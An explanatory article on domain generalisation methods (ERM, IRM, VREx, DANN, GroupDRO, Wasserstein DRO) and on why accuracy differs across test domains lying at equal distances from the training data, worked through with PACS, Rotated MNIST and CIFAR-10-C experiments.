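# Why domain generalisation methods differ in accuracy on test domains equally far from the training data

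## Domain generalisation, its methods and the meaning of distance

Domain generalisation (DG) is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source that supplied no training data. Researchers call each source a domain, which may be a hospital, camera, speaker or drawing style. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, meaning how often each kind of input occurs together with each label. An unseen domain is one used only for testing, and DG methods cannot use its data during training, even without labels. In domain adaptation, a related problem, the training procedure has access to unlabelled examples from the target domain.

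Blanchard and colleagues posed the problem of domain generalisation in 2011 for the automatic sorting of cells in patients' blood samples. Blood data vary from patient to patient, and nobody can collect each new patient's data in advance. In the same year, Torralba and Efros showed how badly image classifiers can perform on datasets they weren't trained on. In one of their cases, recounted by Zhou and colleagues, a classifier trained to recognise people in one photo collection scored 99.6% on that collection and 11.8% on another.

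The running example here is PACS, a dataset that Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* to provide a harder change of domain than earlier datasets offered. It is named after its four domains, which are photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Each domain contains the same seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, for a total of 9,991 images. A typical DG exercise is to train a model on the paintings, cartoons and sketches, then test it on the photographs.

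A common view is that accuracy on the photographs depends on how far they lie from the training domains. To judge how much this explains, we need to know what the methods do and what "far" means.

### What the methods minimise

We write $R_e(f)$ for the average loss of a model $f$ in training domain $e$. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Most methods treat the model as two parts, $f = w \circ \Phi$. The network $\Phi$ turns an input into a vector of features, called the representation, and the final layer $w$ turns that vector into a class.

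**Empirical risk minimisation (ERM)** is the standard baseline. It pools all the training data and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\, R_e(f)$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of examples in domain $e$ and $n$ is the total. With photographs held out of PACS, sketches make up 3,929 of the 8,321 remaining images, so they have 47% of the weight in a plain pool. ERM assumes that new data will follow the same distribution as the pool. An unseen domain breaks that assumption by definition, so the case for ERM in DG is mostly empirical. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ERM was as good as the specialised methods.

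**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** is meant to keep a model from relying on spurious features, which predict the label in the training domains but may not do so elsewhere. A model trained on the pooled domains can pick up such features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows photographed on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, which suggests that it is a spurious feature.

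They also give a small numerical case. One variable, $X_1$, causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes a second variable, $X_2$. The noise has variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of about 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in both. ERM leans on $X_2$ because it predicts well in the pool, and then fails without limit in a domain where something else sets $X_2$ to a million. IRM looks for the representation, here $X_1$, on top of which the same final layer is best in every training domain at once. Enforcing that exactly is expensive, so the practical version adds an invariance penalty to the loss:

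$$\min_f \; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(f) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot f) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

$w$ is a dummy multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. If rescaling the output for one domain alone would lower that domain's loss, the gradient is not zero and the penalty grows. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on invariance and less on average loss. IRM assumes that the relation between the chosen features and the label stays the same in a new domain, though the features themselves may become much rarer or more common.

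**VREx**, short for variance risk extrapolation, works on the losses alone. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, penalise how much the loss varies from one training domain to the next:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e R_e(f) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)$$

With $\beta = 0$ only the sum of losses remains, which is ERM for domains of equal size. As $\beta$ grows, the objective favours equal losses, even if that means a higher loss in the domain where the model does best. The assumption is that new domains will differ in the same ways as the training domains, though perhaps by more. If the loss is flat along those directions, a larger shift along them should do little harm. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish a domain the model has learned poorly from one that is inherently noisy.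 Where one domain is simply harder, the penalty can push the model towards equally bad predictions everywhere.

**Domain-adversarial training** acts on the representation. In the design of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, known as DANN, a second classifier $D$ receives the features and predicts which domain each example came from. Training pits the two networks against each other:

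$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \max_{D} \;\; \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(D \circ \Phi)$$

The domain classifier adjusts its weights to lower its loss $L_{\text{domain}}$, while the feature network adjusts its weights to raise that loss and still classify dogs and horses correctly. This can be done with a layer that passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. If training succeeds, paintings, cartoons and sketches produce features with nearly the same distribution. CDAN and G2DM use variants of the same idea.

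DANN began as a method for domain adaptation, where it could match the training features to those of the target domain. In DG it can match only the training domains to one another, so it relies on the features of photographs then matching too. It also relies on matched features having the same labels, which can fail when classes are more common in some domains than in others. Suppose dogs make up 60% of one domain and 20% of another. Perfectly matched features force the model to predict "dog" equally often in both, so its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 40%.

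**GroupDRO** belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst loss over a set of distributions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, take as their set all mixtures of predefined groups in the training data. In DG the groups are usually the training domains. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them, so the problem reduces to

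$$\min_f \; \max_e \; R_e(f)$$

GroupDRO assumes that new data will be a mixture of the training domains, in any proportions. This would hold for a new hospital whose patients resemble a mix of those at the training hospitals. When the training domains are paintings, cartoons and sketches, the assumption fails for photographs, because no mixture of the three contains any.

A made-up case shows how far these objectives can pull apart. Take three candidate models with the following losses.

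| Model | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.047 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

With domains of equal size, ERM selects A, GroupDRO selects B, and VREx with $\beta = 1{,}000$ selects C. The table includes no losses on photographs, so each choice relies on an assumption about what photographs will be like.

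In practice, the differences between the objectives can also vanish, because a large network can fit its training data perfectly. Once every training loss is close to zero, the worst loss and the variance are too. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to classify the hair colour of celebrities in photographs. ERM and GroupDRO both had 41.1% accuracy on their worst group. After the researchers greatly strengthened the penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from fitting every example, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for GroupDRO and 37.8% for ERM.

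### Distance between domains

A distance between domains is a number for how far apart two distributions lie. The Wasserstein distance is the one with the most intuitive meaning. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the lowest cost of turning one pile of dirt into another, where the cost of moving a unit of dirt depends on how far it travels:

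$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big( \inf_{\pi} \int \|x - x'\|^p \, d\pi(x,x') \Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all transport plans, which are the ways of assigning the mass of $P$ to places in $Q$. With $p = 1$, the distance is mass times distance travelled. In a one-dimensional example, all the training data lie at 0. In one new domain, every example has moved to 2. In another, half the examples have stayed at 0 and half have moved to 4. Both domains are at a distance of 2 from the training data. If the labels have not changed and the classifier's boundary is at 3, the classifier makes no errors in the first domain and gets half the examples wrong in the second. The distance depends on how much mass moved and how far, but not on whether any of it crossed the boundary.

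Two other distances come up often. The Fréchet distance keeps only the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each distribution:

$$d^2 = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\big)$$

For two Gaussian distributions, this equals the squared Wasserstein distance with $p = 2$. For other distributions, it reflects only their means and covariances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) maps each example into a new space, usually of very high dimension, and measures the distance between the two distributions' averages there.

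Any of these distances can be measured between raw inputs or between a model's representations of them, and the two results may be only weakly related. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values but barely changes a good representation. Distances between representations, however, are specific to one model, and their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the final layer's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the distances ten times larger. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by dividing each distance by the distance from the training data to the nearest points that the model misclassifies. A statement that two domains are "equally far away" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which distance is used and in which space.

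With a distance in hand one can state the last family of methods, **DRO over a Wasserstein ball**:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \,:\, W_p(Q,\hat P) \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The ball contains every distribution $Q$ reachable from the training data $\hat P$ at a transport cost of at most $\varepsilon$, and the method minimises the worst loss $\ell$ among them. It needs no list of domains and assumes only that the unseen domain lies inside the ball. If no single example may move further than a radius $r$, the worst-case loss equals the average loss after an adversary moves each example to the point within $r$ where the loss is highest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses this result to connect the method to adversarial training, a common defence against deliberately altered inputs.

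The radius is hard to choose. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a broad set of distributions can produce overly pessimistic models, because training then accounts for implausible cases. In PACS, for example, a ball wide enough to reach from sketches to photographs also includes a huge number of distributions of images that no one would draw or photograph.

### What the distance guarantees

The best-known theoretical link between distance and accuracy comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a yes-or-no task with one training domain $S$ and one target domain $T$. Leaving aside a term for finite samples, every classifier $h$ in a given class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

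$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

In words, target error is at most source error plus half the divergence between the domains plus $\lambda$. The term $\lambda$ is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$, the classifier that makes this sum smallest. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight of the same name.) The divergence is a distance that depends on the class of classifiers, $\mathcal{H}$. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the two disagree in $S$ and how often they disagree in $T$, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

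The proof combines three inequalities. When $h$ is wrong about a target example, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement in $T$. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in $S$ plus half the divergence. In $S$, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

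Suppose a classifier that separates horses from everything else misclassifies 5% of examples in its training domain. The divergence to the unseen domain is 0.40, half of which is 20%. The best joint classifier has a 1% error on each domain, so $\lambda$ is 2%. The upper bound on target error is therefore 5% + 20% + 2% = 27%. The corresponding lower bound, 5% − 20% − 2%, is below zero, so any target error from 0 to 27% is consistent with the theorem.

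So two unseen domains at the same divergence can produce very different errors without contradicting the theory. The divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, while the error of $h$ depends only on the pair $h$ and $h^*$. Disagreement between these two may rise by the full 20 points in one domain and not at all in another, where a different pair accounts for the maximum. Mehra and colleagues measured a different distance, the Wasserstein distance in the representation, and found that a single method's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% among unseen domains at the same distance.

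For large networks, the ceiling may be useless. A flexible class of classifiers very likely includes one that separates photographs from sketches almost perfectly. If it also includes one that gives every image the same label, the two classifiers disagree on nearly all of one domain and almost none of the other. Half the divergence is then close to 100%, so the theorem allows almost any error rate on the test domain.

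In DG, neither the divergence nor $\lambda$ can be estimated for the unseen domain during training, because the first requires examples from that domain and the second requires labels for them. Methods such as DANN can only shrink the divergence among the training domains, which they can estimate from the domain classifier's error rate $\epsilon$. Ganin and colleagues use the formula $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, so an error rate of 50%, the same as guessing, gives a distance of 0, and perfect separation gives 2. But a representation can easily have a small divergence and a large $\lambda$. For example, one that turns every picture into the same vector makes all domains identical but leaves no way to tell a dog from a house.

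### The leave-one-domain-out average

Since theory gives no more than a ceiling, researchers compare methods by experiment. The usual score is the leave-one-domain-out average. For a dataset with $N$ domains, they hold out one domain, train on the other $N-1$, measure accuracy on the one held out, and repeat until each domain has had its turn:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy on domain $i$ of a model trained on all the others. On PACS, for instance, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 88.1% on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches for ERM, an average of 85.7%. The protocol remains in use. *CrossFlowDG* (2026) applies it to PACS and to three other common datasets: VLCS, which combines four photo collections, OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita, which has wild animals from camera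 traps in four places.

Rotating the test domain is practical because datasets with labelled domains are scarce and most have only a few domains, so permanently setting one aside for testing would make the result depend on that choice. Rotation uses every domain for both training and testing, and yields one number that others can try to beat. If the domains are random draws from a larger population of domains, the average also estimates accuracy on the next one drawn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state this assumption for a closely related procedure, which chooses a model's settings by holding out one training domain at a time. For PACS, it would mean treating photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches as a random sample of all the ways to depict a horse.

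The average also gives each domain equal weight whatever its size, so a single photograph in PACS counts more than twice as much as a single sketch. Each held-out domain requires its own training run, so the 85.7% on PACS is an average across four separately trained models, not the accuracy of any one model.

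## Drawings and photographs at the same distance: an experiment from 2022

If distance from the training data decided accuracy, a model would do equally well on any two unseen domains that lie equally far away. Mehra and colleagues checked this in 2022 by plotting accuracy against distance for several DG methods and many unseen domains. They concluded that results on a few benchmark domains are a poor guide to results on others, and made the same argument in a workshop paper, *Do Domain Generalization Methods Generalize Well?*

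### Training domains, test domains and methods

Mehra and colleagues split PACS arbitrarily, training their models on its cartoons and sketches and testing them on its paintings and photographs. Two test domains give only two points on a plot, so they created more test domains by corrupting held-out cartoons and sketches. They used twelve kinds of corruption, each at several strengths: four of noise, three of blur, spatter, elastic distortion, and changes to contrast, brightness and saturation. Stronger corruptions generally lie further from the training data, so each kind forms a line of points on the plot.

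A parallel experiment used Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each domain is an angle of rotation. The models trained on digits at 0° and 15°. The unseen domains were digits at 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, along with corrupted copies of the training domains' test images. The nine corruptions included scaling, fog and shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in poor light.

The experiment covered four methods. Wasserstein matching (WM), which Mehra and colleagues devised themselves, adds a distance between the training domains to the average loss $R$:

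$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; R(w\circ\Phi)+\sum_{k} W_2^2(D_k,\,D_{-k})$$

Here $D_k$ stands for the features of training domain $k$ and $D_{-k}$ for the features of all the other training domains. With two training domains, cartoons and sketches, the sum is twice the squared distance between them. G2DM has the same goal but uses domain-adversarial training, with one extra classifier per training domain to distinguish that domain from the rest. CDAN also gives these classifiers information about the class of each image.

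For VREx, the fourth method, Mehra and colleagues fixed the penalty weight $\beta$ at 1, which is low. If the loss is 0.10 on cartoons and 0.20 on sketches, the average is 0.15 and the variance is 0.0025, so the penalty makes up less than 2% of the total. Their VREx models may therefore have been close to ERM models. The four methods do not include ERM itself, IRM or GroupDRO, so we cannot use the experiment to compare a specialised method with ERM, the standard baseline.

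For PACS, the researchers started from ResNet-50, a common image network already trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection. They added layers that reduce the representation to 128 numbers, because estimating a Wasserstein distance in a larger space takes more images than PACS has.

### How they measured the distance

The calculation begins with a trained model's features $z$ for every training and test image, each paired with the image's true label $y$. Moving one point to another then costs

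$$c\big((z,y),(z',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|z-z'\|^2 & \text{if } y=y'\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'\end{cases}$$

The infinite cost means that a dog in a cartoon can only be matched with a dog in a painting. The squared distance $W_2^2$ is the lowest average cost per point of matching the two sets. An infinite cost also makes the distance infinite whenever two domains contain different shares of dogs, so a practical calculation has to balance the classes first or use a large finite cost.

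To remove the arbitrary scale of the representation, Mehra and colleagues take each training point and find the nearest place in the representation where the model would misclassify it. They do this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard way of searching for small changes that fool a classifier. Together, these misclassified points form a new distribution, $P_{\text{adv}}$, on which the model's accuracy is zero. Its distance from the training data $P_S$ serves as the unit of measurement:

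$$\text{normalised distance of } P_T=\frac{W_2(P_S,P_T)}{W_2(P_S,P_{\text{adv}})}$$

Suppose the features lie on a line, all the training dogs are at 0, and the model labels everything at 3 or above a horse. The unit of distance is then 3, so a new domain whose dogs are all at 1.5 has a normalised distance of 0.5.

Accuracy could reach zero at a normalised distance of 1 or more, but it doesn't have to. If all the dogs move to 3.6, or all move to −3.6, the domain is at a distance of 1.2, but the model gets every dog wrong in the first case and every dog right in the second. Distances below 1 limit how far accuracy can fall. At 0.5, accuracy in this example cannot fall below 75%, because the worst case is for a quarter of the dogs to move to 3 while the rest stay where they are ($\sqrt{0.25 \times 3^2}=1.5$).

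Mehra and colleagues measure distance between features because distance between raw images can be almost meaningless. In one check, they trained WM on digits rotated by up to 60° and tested it on digits rotated by 75°. Accuracy was about 95%, although the normalised distance between the raw images was about 5.

The method needs the true labels of the unseen domain. It can help to explain a model's accuracy on photographs after a test, but it cannot predict that accuracy for a user who has only unlabelled photographs.

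### Accuracy at similar distances

As theory suggests, accuracy fell quickly as the unseen domains got further from the training data, but it also varied a good deal among domains at the same distance. Mehra and colleagues found that G2DM's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% on domains at a normalised distance of 1.2, so it made 2.5 times as many errors on the worst domain as on the best. In plots covering narrower ranges of distance, accuracy varied by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

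They also report that paintings and photographs lay at similar distances from the training data, while accuracy on them differed by about 15 points. This may well be the same observation as the 15-point range for G2DM, which scored 89.64% on photographs and 75.68% on paintings. If so, the spread of 5 to 7 points is a better guide to how much accuracy varies among the corrupted domains. Those domains are fairly small, since a tenth of the cartoons and sketches is about 630 images. An accuracy near 80% therefore has a standard error of 1.6 points from the choice of images alone. Comparisons between corruptions should be somewhat more precise, because all the corruptions start from the same images.

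The photographs lie slightly nearer to the training data than the paintings do in the plots, so distance could account for some of their advantage, but such a small difference seems unlikely to account for all of it. A more likely reason is that the networks had been trained on many photographs before the experiment began. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) gives the same explanation for the high accuracy of DG methods on the photographs in PACS.

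Pretraining on ImageNet helps any method that starts from the same network, so it can produce a large gap between two test domains without favouring one method over another. To show that the choice of test domain affects which method looks best, we need cases where the methods respond differently. Mehra and colleagues found one among the digits, where WM did better than the other methods under scaling but worse under shot noise. They found another in their PACS results.

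### WM against G2DM

Mehra and colleagues give exact accuracies on paintings and photographs for WM and G2DM. The averages and differences below follow from those figures.

| | Paintings | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WM | 73.24% | 91.55% | 82.40% |
| G2DM | 75.68% | 89.64% | 82.66% |
| WM minus G2DM | −2.44 | +1.91 | −0.26 |

G2DM is more accurate on paintings and WM is more accurate on photographs. G2DM's average accuracy is only about a quarter of a point higher, so the average alone doesn't show how differently the two methods behave. On a mixture of paintings and photographs like those in PACS, WM is more accurate if photographs make up more than 56% of the total, and G2DM is more accurate otherwise.

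The ranking also depends on the measure. Accuracy only counts whether the top prediction is right, while cross-entropy loss depends on the probability the model gave to the correct class. WM has the lower loss in both domains (0.82 against 1.16 on paintings, and 0.35 against 0.45 on photographs), so the ranking by loss does not change between them. G2DM classified more paintings correctly but on average gave lower probabilities to the right answers, probably because it gave very high probabilities to some wrong ones.

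The ranking by accuracy does not change everywhere, either. On digits at 30°, G2DM scored 93.86% and WM 92.11%. At 45°, which was clearly harder, G2DM still led, with 70.58% to WM's 65.59%.

The differences on PACS amount to about 50 paintings and 32 photographs. If we treat the two models' errors as independent, each difference is a little under two standard errors, so the choice of test images alone might just about explain either one. But both models were tested on the same images, so the comparison is probably more precise than that.

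Training adds another source of noise, because two runs of the same method can differ in accuracy when they start from different random weights and process the images in a different order. Mehra and colleagues give one figure per method and domain, without error bars or the number of runs. For scale, *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reprints PACS results for eight established methods, with standard errors of 0.4 to 1.8 points on paintings. Those errors are for averages over repeated runs, and single runs vary more.

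The 2022 results may also be noisy. Mehra and colleagues combined G2DM with DR-DG, their own additional training procedure, and raised one of its settings in three equal steps. Accuracy on photographs rose from 84.43% to 89.40%, then fell to 85.74%. The setting could really have such an uneven effect, but random variation between runs seems at least as likely. If single runs vary by several points, a change in ranking based on differences of about 2 points is weak evidence. The gap of 14 to 18 points between paintings and photographs is much harder to attribute to chance.

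### Comparing distances between models

Each model has its own distances, which further complicates the claim that methods change rank "at equal distance". For example, a set of blurred cartoons might lie 6 units from the training data in two models, while the misclassified points lie 5 units away on average in one model and 4 in the other. Dividing by these averages gives the cartoons a normalised distance of 1.2 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. Even after normalising, a domain can therefore be closer to the training data in one model than in another.

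This objection does not undermine the finding that one model's accuracy varies among equidistant domains, because all the distances come from the same representation. Comparing WM with G2DM also requires the two test domains to be about equally far from the training data in both models.

Later work by two of the same researchers suggests that distances are less useful when we compare models. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2024), in *Test-time Assessment of a Model's Performance on Unseen Domains via Optimal Transport*, developed a distance that uses the model's own predictions instead of the unseen domain's true labels, and adds a finite penalty for matching points whose labels differ. For a fixed model on PACS, the correlation between this distance and accuracy was −0.93. They then tested whether the distance could be used to identify the most accurate of eight network architectures on a given test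 domain, after training all eight with ERM on the same data. The average correlation on PACS was −0.62. On VLCS, the correlation was −0.80 for a fixed model and averaged −0.40 when comparing architectures.

The correlation of −0.93 is compatible with the 2022 experiment. In the 2024 work, the researchers took one unseen domain, such as paintings, and corrupted it in different ways and to different degrees. Stronger corruption increases the distance and lowers the accuracy, so the correlation is strong. They did not test whether accuracy is the same on paintings and photographs at the same distance. A correlation of −0.93 also leaves room for variation. If accuracy across the corrupted domains has a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical deviation from a straight line is still $15\sqrt{1-0.93^2}$, or about 5.5 points, which is close to the spread in the 2022 close-ups.

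Measuring all distances in a single fixed network is one way to keep them from differing between models. Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, using the Fréchet distance in a network trained on ImageNet, and reached a conclusion almost opposite to that of the 2022 experiment. They picked one PACS domain for testing, trained with ERM on one other domain, and then added the remaining domains to the training set one by one, keeping the number of training images constant. With each addition, the distance between training and test data fell and test accuracy rose. They concluded that the distance entirely explained the accuracy.

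The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the number of training domains also rose at every step. Sivaprasad and colleagues argue that a greater variety of domains pushes a network towards features that the domains share, and their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of distance. It also follows one test domain at a time, so it shows that accuracy on sketches improves as the training data get closer to sketches, but not that two test domains at the same distance have the same accuracy. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2022), a larger study of models trained with ERM, found that an early version of Ben-David and colleagues' theory did not tightly explain the models' accuracy on unseen domains in three popular datasets.

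### ERM and IRM on the same two test domains

Results from 2026 cover some of the missing methods. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Cheng and Li (2026) propose a method that keeps only the parts of a representation that strongly affect correct predictions. They compare it with seven others on PACS, training on two domains and testing on the other two. One of their six splits is the same as in the 2022 experiment, with cartoons and sketches for training. The table includes their results for ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and CDANN, a form of domain-adversarial training that takes class labels into account.

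| Method | First test domain | Second test domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.92% | 80.66% | 84.79% |
| IRM | 86.77% | 65.87% | 76.32% |
| GroupDRO | 85.74% | 65.39% | 75.57% |
| CDANN | 83.16% | 63.85% | 73.51% |

IRM trails ERM by about 2 points on one test domain and by about 15 on the other, so the average difference of 8.5 points is far from both. But unlike WM and G2DM, these four methods rank in the same order on both domains. Of all eight methods, only ERM and a method called MLDG change order. MLDG is half a point better than ERM on the first domain and 3 points worse on the second.

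It is less clear which column belongs to which test domain. Cheng and Li label the columns only as first and second accuracy. They write the test pair as "A+P", for art and photo, so the first column should contain the results on paintings. ERM would then have 89% on paintings and 81% on photographs, whereas both methods with exact figures from 2022 did far better on photographs. Most other evidence agrees with the 2022 pattern. Sivaprasad and colleagues trained six networks in three ways, each time on three PACS domains, and accuracy was 6 to 23 points higher on photographs than on paintings in all 18 cases. Every method in the table by Yang and colleagues was also more accurate on photographs than on paintings.

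This suggests that Cheng and Li may have swapped the two figures. But the order looks right in other rows of their table. For example, when they trained ERM on paintings and cartoons and tested it on "P+S", the accuracies were 99.3% and 74.2%. If those were swapped, the model would have classified 99% of sketches correctly but only 74% of photographs, which would be very strange. So if there was a swap, it affected the row for cartoons and sketches but not the whole table. Either way, the differences between methods are the same size, but it is unclear whether the 15-point difference between ERM and IRM is for photographs or paintings.

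The cause of the 15-point gap is also uncertain. The gap is far larger than the standard errors that Yang and colleagues list, so ordinary variation between runs probably does not explain it. Differences in how the researchers set up the methods might be the cause. Cheng and Li do not name the network they used for PACS, and they do not report error bars or the number of runs. Their figures for IRM and GroupDRO are within about one point of each other in all twelve combinations of training pair and test domain. The two objectives are very different, so some shared feature of the training set-up may have mattered more than either objective. CaSN(IRM), which combines the IRM penalty with another objective, scored 81.3% on the second test domain, slightly more than ERM, so the penalty does not lead to low accuracy there in every implementation.

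The difference largely disappears with three training domains instead of two. In the results that Yang and colleagues reprint, ERM and IRM differ by 0.1 points on paintings and 0.5 on photographs.

Cheng and Li also report no distances between domains. Paintings and photographs were about equally far from cartoons and sketches in the 2022 models, but those models were trained with different methods and perhaps used a different network. In an IRM model, the two domains could be at quite different distances. The 2026 results therefore show that the gap between two methods can depend heavily on the test domain, but not that it does so when the test domains are equally far from the training data.

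Which method does better also depends on the training domains. Tested on sketches, Cheng and Li's IRM model beat ERM by 6.2 points after training on paintings and cartoons, but lost to it by 4.8 points after training on paintings and photographs.

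## One classifier under many image corruptions

In the 2022 PACS experiment, the rankings changed because of small differences between separately trained models. A simpler test is to use one trained model and change only the test images. If accuracy still varies among test sets equally far from the training data, neither the choice of method nor randomness in training can be the cause.

In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 50,000 training images, then tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, fog and changes of contrast, each at five strengths. Each combination of corruption and strength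 forms a test set of 10,000 images that can serve as an unseen domain. All the test sets use the same photographs and labels.

Xie and colleagues measured each test set's distance from the training data in the model's representation, pooling all the classes. They used both the Fréchet distance and MMD, and for each measure they picked out two test sets at almost the same distance.

| | Nearer test set | Accuracy | Further test set | Accuracy |
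|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 223.36 | 61.06% | 224.04 | 46.99% |
| MMD | 87.63 | 66.53% | 88.35 | 47.73% |

In the first row, the distances differ by 0.3% and the accuracies by 14 points. With 10,000 images per set, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point, so the accuracy gap is around 20 times what the choice of images would typically produce. This is much firmer evidence than the 2-point differences between WM and G2DM on PACS.

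However, the two pairs were chosen to make a point and are not typical. Over all the corrupted test sets, the same model's error had a rank correlation of 0.964 with the Fréchet distance, and a straight line accounted for 86% of the variance. Assuming a standard deviation of 15 points in accuracy, as before, the typical deviation from the line is about 5.7 points, though part of that may arise only because the true relationship is curved. Distance therefore predicts this model's accuracy on corrupted images well in general, but it can still predict badly for a particular pair.

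### Why direction matters

For example, suppose the representation has two dimensions and two equally common classes, each Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. One class is centred at −2 on the horizontal axis and the other at +2, and the classifier's boundary is the vertical line at 0. A point is misclassified only if it lies more than two standard deviations from its class's centre towards the boundary, so accuracy is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

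Now move each class by exactly 2 units without changing its shape. Matching points only within their own class, as Mehra and colleagues did, the Wasserstein distance is 2 whichever way the classes move. Moving every point by 2 achieves that cost, and no other plan can be cheaper, because the centre of each class has to travel 2 units. Accuracy depends only on $c_1$ and $c_2$, the distances by which the two classes move away from the boundary (negative if they move towards it or across it):

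$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big[\Phi(2+c_1)+\Phi(2+c_2)\big]$$

| How the classes move | Accuracy | Class-matched Wasserstein distance | Pooled Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parallel to the boundary | 97.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Both to the right | 75.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Towards each other | 50.0% | 2 | 1.24 |
| Apart | almost 100% | 2 | 1.89 |

When both classes move right, the left-hand class ends up centred on the boundary and the model misclassifies half of it, while the right-hand class moves further from the boundary. When the classes move towards each other, they end up in the same place and the model does no better than chance. Accuracy on four domains equally far from the training data therefore ranges from 50% to almost 100%, depending only on which way the classes move relative to the boundary.

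The last column (the square root of the Fréchet formula given earlier) shows that pooling the classes can make distance a worse guide to harm. The most harmful movement has the smallest Fréchet distance because it changes only the spread, not the overall average. The simplest form of MMD, the distance between the two overall averages, is 0 for both the third and fourth rows.

The direction of a shift can also change which of two classifiers is more accurate. Suppose a second classifier uses the same features but has its boundary tilted by 45 degrees, so that it relies equally on the horizontal and vertical positions. Before any shift, its accuracy is 92.1%, compared with 97.7% for the first classifier. If both classes move up by 2 units, the first stays at 97.7% and the second drops to 74.9%. If they instead move 2 units diagonally down and to the right, parallel to the tilted boundary, the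 first drops to 86.0% and the second stays at 92.1%. Real comparisons are more complicated because DG methods also differ in the features they learn, but a difference in boundaries alone can reverse a ranking.

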